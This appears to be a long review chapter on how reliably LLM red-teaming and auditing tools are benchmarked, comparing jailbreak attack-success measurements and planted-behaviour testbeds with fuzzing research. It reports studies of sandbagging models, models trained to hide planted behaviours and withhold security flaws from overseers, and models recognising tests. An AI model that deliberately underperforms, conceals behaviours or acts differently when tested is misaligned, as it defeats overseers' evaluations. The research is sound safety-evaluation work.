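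Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. They sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. With one reply per request, the ASR was zero under all three judges. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% under a judge that looks for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model. One author read the replies informally and estimated about 42%. Repetition therefore seems to be a strong baseline even at an ordinary temperature, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the judge.

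The team that reproduced DARWIN used the same kind of baseline when it replaced the fuzzer's evolutionary algorithm with random choices. A red-teaming tool needs an equivalent comparison with plain repetition, using the same number of replies, the same settings and the same judge.

### Counting queries

Researchers can also give every tool the same budget. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 tools with a shared limit on the number of replies from the target, counting refusals and any replies a tool collected while preparing its attack. Two of the tools were TAP, which uses a second language model to plan its prompts, and Best-of-N, which relies on many random attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 200 requests, their order depended on the limit:

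| Limit on replies per request | TAP | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

Best-of-N's lead at 100 replies comes from only nine requests and could be due to chance, but TAP's large early lead had clearly disappeared by then. AFL and AFLFast also changed places on *nm*.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed a larger difference between two tools by changing their budgets. On the model Vicuna, one tool, which rewrites requests, scored 64% with up to 25 replies per request, while the other, DeepInception, scored 32% with one reply. When both could collect up to five replies, DeepInception scored 66% and the rewriting tool 16%. The number of replies may not explain the whole reversal, because the rewriting tool also went from five separate searches to one. Nguyen and colleagues ran each experiment only once and did not test for statistical significance.

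A limit on replies leaves out a tool's other work, just as Beacon's short fuzzing times left out its long preparation. ReNeLLM, one of the tools in *Fair ASR*, needed an average of only 3.9 replies from the target, but it called a second language model many times before sending each prompt. He and colleagues count these calls separately from the target's replies instead of combining them into a total for computing power, partly because outsiders can't tell how much computation a company's closed model uses. Their paper also introduces a new tool that makes few calls to either model, so they have an interest in this way of counting.

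The best budget depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone attacking a commercial service might lose their account after a few suspicious queries, while someone with a downloaded model can query it as often as their hardware allows. If one tool has the higher success rate at five replies and another at 10,000, the first could be more dangerous to the commercial service and the second to the downloaded model.

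### The attacker model

Many red-teaming tools use a language model to write or improve their prompts. A more capable attacker model can raise a tool's ASR even if the tool's method stays the same. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models with four tools. They first removed the attacker models' safety training so that refusals would not count as a lack of skill. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker.

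A new tool may therefore beat an older one because it uses a newer attacker model. FuzzJIT may have benefited from a newer version of Fuzzilli in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by running every tool with the same attacker model, but the choice of that model can still favour some tools.

He and colleagues tested this by replacing one small attacker model, Qwen2.5 7B, with another of the same size, Mistral 7B. On the main set of requests, AutoDAN's average attack success rate rose from 27.7% to 49.0%, which lifted it out of last place among the seven tools that use an attacker model. The averages for the other six changed by at most 5.1 percentage points. Most of the ranking was therefore fairly robust, but a researcher who used only Qwen would have badly underestimated AutoDAN.

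Other settings can have similar effects. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report how ASR varies across versions of the same tool as well as the result for one version. This resembles the advice to report a fuzzer's results with the conditions that would change them.

### When the judge is wrong

A comparison can still mislead when every tool has the same budget and attacker model, because the judge makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, with one reply per request:

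E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Here, E(ASR) is the average measured success rate and a is the true success rate. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge labels as successes. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failures that the judge labels as successes.

They give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable, with a true success rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the replies from each model, but it makes different kinds of mistakes. These error rates produce the measured rates in their example:

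| | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

Model B looks 14 percentage points less safe, although the two models are equally safe. Testing more requests would only make the false difference look more certain.

If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can reverse the formula:

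a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives the correct value of 0.5 for both models. However, to estimate the error rates, researchers need a sample of human verdicts for each target model, and a separate one for each tool if they are comparing tools. Chouldechova and colleagues found that red-teaming papers rarely report a judge's accuracy separately for each model.

There is evidence that judges' error rates differ between the models being attacked. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. When they used a fixed rule to judge the results of another attack, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the results, Haiku's rate was higher, at 64% compared with 36% for Sonnet.

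Judges can also favour particular tools. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight tools on three models with the same 50 requests, using the three judges from their repetition test. The table shows the average ASR for four of the tools.

| Tool | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation-based attack | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
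| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation-based attack ranked first of the eight under the refusal-phrase judge and last under the language-model judge. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to the attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The refusal-phrase judge counted these as successes because they contained no refusal. AFL's rule for unique crashes similarly inflated MemLock's score by counting the same few bugs many times.

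It is harder to say which ranking is right. The language model was stricter than the classifier on the translation-based attack but more lenient on DeepInception, and nobody had checked either judge against human verdicts in this setting. The same language model also helped write prompts for PAP, which it ranked first. This could have given PAP an unfair advantage, just as measuring every fuzzer's coverage on a build made for FishFuzz could favor FishFuzz.

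False positives also accumulate as a tool makes more attempts. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks, and its mistakes are independent, a tool that collects 100 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. A judge's mistakes may therefore inflate the success rate of a tool that makes many attempts more than that of a tool that makes only a few.

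*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence of this. Human reviewers checked replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, and the researchers adjusted each tool's success rate by the share of these verdicts that were correct. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from first place to last. The adjustment is rough because it ignores successes the judge missed. It may also lower the rate too much for a tool with several positive verdicts on the same request, since only one has to be correct for the tool to have succeeded.

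The title refers to the finding that four other judges did little better than chance at separating real successes from false ones. That result applies only to replies the first judge had already marked as harmful, which leaves out the many obvious refusals that most judges would classify correctly. It therefore doesn't mean half of all automated verdicts are wrong.

Some judge errors change the scores without changing the ranking. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if a judge called it successful ten times in a row. This made ASRs 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict, but PAIR still came first, followed by TAP and Best-of-N. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, which made its verdicts consistent. However, the test used a very small set of requests, and a consistent judge can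 still make the same mistake every time.

### Requests that are not harmful

A judge can't make up for unsuitable requests. The 160 requests in Chu and colleagues' comparison were meant to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, but models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. In some categories, such as adult content, models complied with 80% to 94%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a model could answer many of the requests without violating any reasonable reading of the policies. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy if a model complied, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Several asked whether the model could do something forbidden, and a model can answer that without doing it.

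Magma's canaries have the same fault when their conditions are broader than the real bugs. In a comparison of red-teaming tools, harmless requests mostly raise every tool's score and leave fewer requests that can distinguish the tools. They distort a comparison of models more, because a model that answers them will look less safe than one that refuses.

Unsuitable requests also undermine comparisons between categories of harm. Chu and colleagues reported that political activities had the highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at over 0.80. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the requests had not been matched for difficulty across categories. The rate may have been highest only because the political requests were easier to answer, or less harmful, than the others.

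Even if the original requests are harmful, a tool may change their meaning. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens. The researchers automatically reworded 97 harmful requests, sent the new versions to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and looked for cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a reworded one. Three automated judges identified 312 such cases by majority vote, and three researchers then checked them all by hand.

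The reviewers confirmed only 19 of the 312 apparent failures. In 159 cases, the new wording had lost the harmful intent of the original, so the model had no reason to refuse. In another 94, the intent had survived or was unclear, but the model had not really complied. The remaining 40 were unclear or the reviewers reached no majority. Among all the reworded versions of requests that the models had originally refused, the apparent failure rate was about 9%, while the confirmed rate was about 0.6%.

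*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* also shows why a quick check of the reworded requests would have missed the problem. Of 150 requests sampled from the whole set, 89% had kept their harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the requests behind the 312 apparent failures. Models refuse most harmful requests, so searching for replies that are not refusals tends to pick out the few requests that have become harmless.

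The errors could also have distorted a comparison of rewording methods. One method produced 100 apparent failures, of which three were real, while another produced 95, of which eight were real. These numbers are too small to show which method is better. The total of 19 may also be too low, because the researchers checked only the cases the automated judges had flagged and agreed with each other only moderately.

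Repeating the test would not have exposed these errors. When the researchers sent the 312 prompts four more times, the automated judges again classified about 80% of the replies as compliant. If rerunning a fuzzer's input causes another crash, the tester knows that the program fails on that input. A repeated verdict of compliance is weaker evidence, because a harmless request will get a helpful answer every time and the judge can make the same mistake each time.

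### When no rate is needed

Chouldechova and colleagues accept that their conditions don't apply to all red-teaming. Many testers only want examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. One genuine harmful reply proves that the model can behave that way, whether the tool needed one attempt or 10,000. The developer can start working on the problem without knowing the ASR, just as a programmer can fix a bug without knowing how the fuzzer that found it compares with others.

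Someone still has to check that the example is genuine. A long list of confirmed examples can't show that one tool is better than another, just as a list of new software bugs can't show that one fuzzer is better than another.

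## Can hidden behaviours be planted in models like bugs in programs?

A single harmful reply can prove that a model is able to misbehave, but a low test score doesn't prove that it lacks an ability. The same model might do better with another prompt, more memory or a little training, so the score is only a lower bound. To measure how much an elicitation tool misses, researchers need models whose abilities they already know, just as fuzzing researchers needed programs with known bugs.

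### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, lists a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, dated 17 November 2026. That run used a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). ARC Prize's main table gives only the 100% score.

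ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses an earlier version of the model to explain the two set-ups. In the standard one, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. Depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard set-up and between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted one.

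ARC Prize reports both because the standard set-up compares models under equal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Confusing the two can exaggerate progress. The main table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much higher GPT-5.6 scores to the same two features. Part of the jump therefore probably came from the set-up.

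A tester can also give a model too much help. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in a third set-up that let the model write and run its own code, and described the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguished revealing an ability from supplying it in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. In their terms, a model exhibits an ability if it gives good answers to typical questions, and possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it give good answers. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. An ability is hidden from testers who don't know a prompt that brings it out.

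The team created hidden abilities by training models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password serves as ground truth. The team then applied elicitation methods without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance they recovered. If a model solves 20% of problems without the password and 60% with it, a method that raises its score to 50% has recovered three-quarters of the hidden performance.

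Prompting often fails to show a model's full ability, so the team concentrated on further training. For tasks with long answers, such as computer programs, training on one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, sometimes even those behind a different password.

Poor demonstrations, written by a weaker model, worked less well. Models trained on them did better than the weaker model but fell short of their own full ability. This is a problem for testers who suspect a model can do something they can't do themselves, because they can't write good demonstrations of it. When testers could still recognise good answers, reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for those answers) often recovered most of the missing ability.

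### The auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models had hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether people could detect such abilities without knowing which models had them. One team prepared five models, and a second team had to identify which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

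Two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, were sandbaggers. Cedar imitated a smaller model on many tests, while Oak underperformed only on a set of computer security puzzles. To qualify as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. This requirement serves the same purpose as an input that proves one of Magma's bugs can be triggered. The other three models were benign, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse suspicion.

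The testers first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three benign models and recommended releasing only Cedar, which was not benign. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called all five benign.

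The strangest false alarm involved Yew, a copy of a small model that the testers already had as a trusted reference. The first team had added layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger. The testers expected a model of that size to perform better and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

Training on a single correct demonstration worked much better than the other methods. It raised Cedar's scores above the level that the password unlocked. The testers ran out of time to try it on Oak's security puzzles, but in a later experiment it raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The password raises that score by only 13 points, so by the usual measure the training "recovered" more than 250% of the hidden performance. Oak therefore seems to have also learned something new from the demonstration.

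Some benign models also improved with training, one by ten points on a difficult science test. At tic-tac-toe, the computer opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. An improvement therefore doesn't prove that the model was holding back, though training is a good way to get a higher, more realistic score. Taylor and colleagues recommend training to remove possible sandbagging and consider detecting it an unsolved problem.

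The study had one team of testers examine ten models, five of them from a practice game, which is too small a sample to show how often such methods fail. The difficulty of detection also depended on how the models were made. In the practice game, which used simpler models, the testers caught one of the two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that directly trained underperformance may be harder to detect than accidental underperformance. A password lock, though, may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises from a model's own goals.

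### A collection of 56 models

Two sandbagging models are too few to rank tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set, with 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters its users, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

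A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acts as the tester. It chats with the target, uses any extra tool it has, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A judge model counts the trial as a success if one guess is right. The team ran 16 trials for each of 13 tool configurations on every model. This table shows some of the results.

| Tools available to the tester | Success rate |
|---|---|
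| Chat, plus many automatically written texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the target | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies with their opening words fixed in advance | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools use a helper model to produce a large, varied batch of tests. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the trials that offered plain text completion, the tester never used it.

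This ranking didn't hold across the collection. The text-completion tool succeeded in about 85% of trials on models trained on documents, but its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% on models trained on conversations. On the hardest group, models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

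A tool that asks a model to continue a document suits models that learned their behaviour from documents, much as LAVA-M suited fuzzers that could match fixed numbers. AuditBench varies the method of planting, which at least makes this problem visible. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which version best represents future models, so researchers should test tools on many kinds. They also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, none of which had the stronger training against confession, and this may have helped the tools on similar models.

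The differences between the best tools can be small, as a newer tool shows. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With it, the AuditBench tester succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. AuditBench reported 58.0% for text completion, but in a separate experiment, so it is unclear whether the add-on or text completion is better.

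### How realistic are planted behaviours?

Training a model on one narrow subject can leave signs that a naturally acquired behaviour might not leave. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours or false beliefs. They compared each model's internal activity with that of the original model it was made from, giving both the opening words of ordinary web pages. The differences revealed the subject of the training even though the pages were unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words such as "culinary".

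An automated tester with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. An interpretability tool could therefore score well on planted behaviours just by recognising that someone had recently trained the model on a narrow subject. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed these signs, but sometimes made the model learn the planted behaviour less well.

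Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find by damaging the rest of the model. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) checked 80 published model organisms (models built to show a particular behaviour) that follow a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' conversation quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's.

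Wang and colleagues retrained the models by another method, which repaired much of this damage. In the models whose general abilities recovered most, the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, also tended to become better at revealing the rule. In a second collection, of 19 models, the logit lens again worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Testing a tool on a damaged model can therefore make the tool seem less useful than it is.

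Traces and damage bias the results in opposite directions, so nobody can correct a tool's score just by assuming that planted behaviours are easier to find. Wang and colleagues propose that builders report a model's general ability and naturalness as well as how reliably it shows the planted behaviour. They also found that mixing in ordinary conversations lowered response quality in some models. They prefer to blend the trained model with the original, which weakens the planted behaviour somewhat but preserves more of the model's other behaviour.

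For hidden abilities, the worst kind of damage is to the ability itself. If it is gone, every elicitation tool will fail, and the failures won't help us evaluate the tools. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) guard against this with three measurements in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their models look for security flaws in code and withhold those that a weaker model, standing in for a human overseer, would miss.

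| Measurement | How it is calculated | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Share of easy flaws reported minus share of hard flaws reported | 90% − 10% = 80% |
| Robustness | 100% minus the average share of hard flaws reported under elicitation | 100% − 30% = 70% |
| Retention | Share of hard flaws that the model identifies in its private reasoning | 60% |

The percentages are invented. In this example, the model can still detect 60% of the hard flaws, although it normally reports only 10%. It may be able to detect more, because a model's output can omit flaws it has detected.

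Finke and colleagues want models that resist elicitation, because success on a model that reveals its hidden behaviour after a few questions is poor evidence about harder cases. They judge that password-locked models only partly resist prompting and don't resist further training at all. They trained their own models to withstand some known elicitation methods, which may make those methods look worse than a method left out of training that is no better in general. The team left out several methods, and results for those are a fairer test.

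Sometimes a model barely shows the behaviour planted in it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 models from a smaller version of AuditBench, built on Qwen 3 14B. Only seven passed a pre-specified check that they clearly showed their documented behaviour. If a tool misses the behaviour in one of the other six, the tool may not be at fault, just as a fuzzer is not at fault for missing one of Magma's impossible bugs.

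Kane and colleagues also tried their tool on behaviours that nobody had planted. The tool trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the trainable parameters change, because a model that already has the behaviour should learn it more easily. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, the model made false claims about running code at 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. For the other two behaviours, the figure was zero.

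This is encouraging evidence that a tool can work on both planted and natural behaviours. However, the tester has to guess the behaviour first, and the team didn't compare the tool with others in a realistic audit. An existing search could also find the natural behaviour. To learn whether tools' rankings on planted behaviours predict their rankings on natural ones, researchers would have to run several tools on both, as Bundt and colleagues did with fuzzers and bugs.

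Shenoy and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by changing when a behaviour entered the model. When the team added two AuditBench behaviours after training the add-on, models described them in 22% and 26% of replies. When the behaviours were already in the original model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Natural behaviours are often present from the start, so the add-on's AuditBench score may overstate how well it works on them.

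### Reached, triggered and detected

Magma records separately whether a fuzzer reaches, triggers and detects a bug. A collection of planted behaviours could do the same:

| Stage | Planted behaviour | Planted underperformance |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | The tool creates the situation in which the behaviour should appear | The tool tests a task on which the model underperforms |
| Triggered | The model shows the behaviour | The hidden ability appears |
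| Detected | The tester names the behaviour | The tester concludes that the model was holding back |

Audits in AuditBench fail at different stages. When the tester could only chat with the target, it rarely discovered that one model praises Anthropic researchers, probably because it seldom posed as one. When the target wrote the user's messages, some of its invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The tester followed this clue and named the behaviour in 15 of 16 trials on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

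Another model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation continues. Petri triggered this behaviour, and its summaries described it, but the tester mistook it for sycophancy. More conversations would not have corrected that mistake. In the auditing games, the testers failed to reach Oak's hidden ability with their best method because they never trained Oak on the security puzzles. With some benign models, they saw a real improvement and drew the wrong conclusion.

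Some of these stages would be easy to record. A program can check whether a prompt contains a password, and a simple classifier could probably tell whether a user claims to work at Anthropic. Flattery has no special trigger, so almost any conversation reaches it. Deciding whether a reply shows the behaviour requires a judge, which can make the errors described in the previous section, although this judge is told what to look for. AuditBench already uses one to measure whether a tool's output contains strong evidence of the planted behaviour, separately from whether the tester names it.

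The stages don't have to occur in order, however. A sanitizer can report a memory error only after it has happened, but a tool that reads a model's internal activity might identify a behaviour that the model never showed. This could help find rare behaviours. But the tool may have detected traces of the planting rather than the behaviour itself, and a benchmark that records only the final guess can't show which.

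## What changes when the target is a model, not a fixed program?

The 2021 version of Magma still contains the same copy of libpng, with the same bugs, as when it was released. A researcher who doubts a published result can download that version and run the fuzzers again. Researchers often can't do this when the target is an AI model on a company's servers, because the company can change the model or switch it off. Other assumptions behind the fuzzing suites also fail for AI models, some even when the model never changes.

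### Targets that disappear or change

Companies regularly retire old models. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of biomedical papers. In 42% of these, the model was already retired at publication or due to be retired within two years. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lasted 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after it was retired. GPT-5 is due to be retired on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release. Red-teaming papers may use a different mix of models, but they are subject to the same retirement dates.

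Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of the 69 that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data. The team could run only five of these and fully reproduced none. One paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, but in the new runs the figure was between about 46% and 55%. The paper did not name the exact version of GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from a change in the model.

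Withdrawn models were an obstacle in at least four of the 18 cases. Missing files and incompatible software versions were more common, and fuzzing researchers face those problems too. Careful authors can prevent those problems, but only the company that withdrew a model can make it available again.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), companies update a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its safety policies and the software that runs it without changing the address users send requests to. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that the model people use may then differ from the one in the published evaluation. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) reports that one such change, in November 2024, sharply shifted a model's prediction error within a day. OpenAI says a pinned version of a model will stay the same,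 but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown to what extent this is true.

Researchers can still compare two tools fairly on a hosted model if they alternate between them over the same days, so that any change to the model affects both. The result applies to the model as it was on those days, and later researchers may be unable to add a third tool. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also recommends archiving the model's raw outputs. Others can then check the judge's verdicts after the model is no longer available, although they can't try new prompts.

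### Replies that vary

A saved crashing input usually crashes the same program in the same way every time, with exceptions such as the file that crashed ImageMagick in different functions on different runs. A language model's replies to the same prompt normally vary. Setting the model's temperature to zero should make the replies identical, because the model then picks the most likely word every time.

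Models often give different replies to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large open model 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different replies. Monteuuis and colleagues also found that some models' replies varied at temperature zero. *GYROval* quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that the company's hosted models can do the same.

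One cause is that servers process several users' requests together. The size of the batch can affect the order in which the server adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences on several types of processor. They hardly mattered for words with a probability near 0 or 1 but were significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

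Setting the temperature to zero would be a poor solution even if it made the model's outputs fully repeatable. A model that complies with a harmful request 30% of the time at its normal temperature might always refuse at zero, and the tester would miss that risk. *GYROval* cites a similar warning that lowering the temperature can bias a measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the model's settings as part of the target and success as a probability.

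A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so testers need to replay a successful prompt and report how often it works. FuzzingBrain-Bench accepts a crash only if three runs out of three produce it. A prompt that works 30% of the time would pass that check less than 3% of the time (0.3³), yet someone who sent it ten times would almost certainly succeed at least once. If a prompt succeeds in 6 of 20 replays, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still runs from about 15% to 52%. Narrowing that to five percentage points either side would take more than 300 replays.

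Repeated trials and significance tests remain useful. Replaying the prompts from one trial shows how reliably those prompts work, but researchers also need to rerun the whole search, as they do with fuzzers, to see whether the tool finds equally good prompts each time.

### No patch to count by

On *cxxfilt*, Klees and colleagues could count bugs because each fix stopped a particular group of crashes. Retraining a model, however, changes its behaviour on many prompts at once. If 100 prompts get a model to write malware and all 100 fail after retraining, they may have exploited one weakness or 20. The new model may also refuse harmless questions about security, which would make it less useful.

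Counting successful prompts instead has the same weakness as counting AFL's "unique" crashes. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 simple techniques into more than 100 million possible attacks and tried a random sample of 1,000 on hosted models. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. They found 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

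The count of 63 depends partly on how many ways the team listed to word each technique, so it doesn't mean Grok has 63 flaws. Listing twice as many would have produced far more possible attacks, but the model would be no weaker. The share of attacks that work is more meaningful. About 6% of this pool is universal against Grok 4.5 and about 2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and anyone with the same pool could estimate this share for another model.

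Comparing two versions of a model doesn't reveal the number of flaws either. The team also tried 500 attacks that an expert had put together. Ten of them were universal for biological requests on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal attacks as Grok 4.3, or more. The developer may have removed ten separate weaknesses, removed one that all ten attacks shared, or added a filter for biological topics.

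Filters are the closest equivalent to a software patch. They are separate programs that companies often use to screen a hosted model's requests and replies. A company could switch off one filter and see which attacks start to work, much as Magma's builders reversed a fix to restore a bug. This would group attacks by the filter that stops them, but outsiders can't do it, and it wouldn't distinguish between weaknesses in the model itself. Planting behaviours in a model provides a list of faults in advance, but they may not resemble natural ones.

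### Developers who train on the test

AI companies care how their models perform in red-teaming and can train a model to refuse any attack they have seen, whereas libpng's maintainers have little reason to care which fuzzer wins a comparison. Timm and colleagues adapted published methods instead of copying prompts word for word, because they expected companies to have blocked the widely shared versions.

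Such training can distort comparisons between tools as well as between models. Suppose an old tool's prompts have been public for two years and a new tool's are still unknown. The old tool may do worse on a current model only because companies have trained against its prompts, and the new tool may lose its advantage once they train against its prompts too. Researchers could check this by running both tools on a model from before either became public, if one is still available.

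MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, keeps its attacks secret to make such training harder. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests, as written and then disguised with known attacks. The paper also withholds the details of the judge, since a company could otherwise tune a model to satisfy the judge. Authorised reviewers can see this material, but most researchers have to take the results on trust.

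Someone who runs a fuzzer on their own computer reveals nothing to the target's developer, but someone who tests a hosted model has to send the prompts to the developer's servers, which makes the test harder to keep secret. Maple and colleagues chose open models partly to control what happens to their prompts, and partly because the terms of some hosted services may forbid such testing.

In their benchmark, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 oddly gave fewer unsafe replies to disguised requests than to plain ones. Training against known attacks may have taught them to refuse anything that looks like an attack. Alternatively, they may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or the judge may have made mistakes. On a sample labelled by people, the judge marked 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Its error rate on safe replies must have been lower on the full benchmark, where it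 marked only 18.65% of all replies to attacks as unsafe, but even a much lower rate could reverse a small difference.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may detect that a request looks artificial and respond differently, whereas libpng processes a picture the same way whether it comes from a fuzzer or a web browser. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They gave each model 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and the rest from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked up to five questions about each.

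The score works like Â₁₂, the share of wins. It is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real session, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model from each of the three companies with hosted models in the study scored higher than its predecessors.

About 11% of the variation in ratings of real sessions came from which model had produced them, a flaw that Li and colleagues partly corrected for. Their results show that a model can recognise a test when asked, but not that it does so unprompted during a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it studied, but this doesn't show that the models act on the difference.

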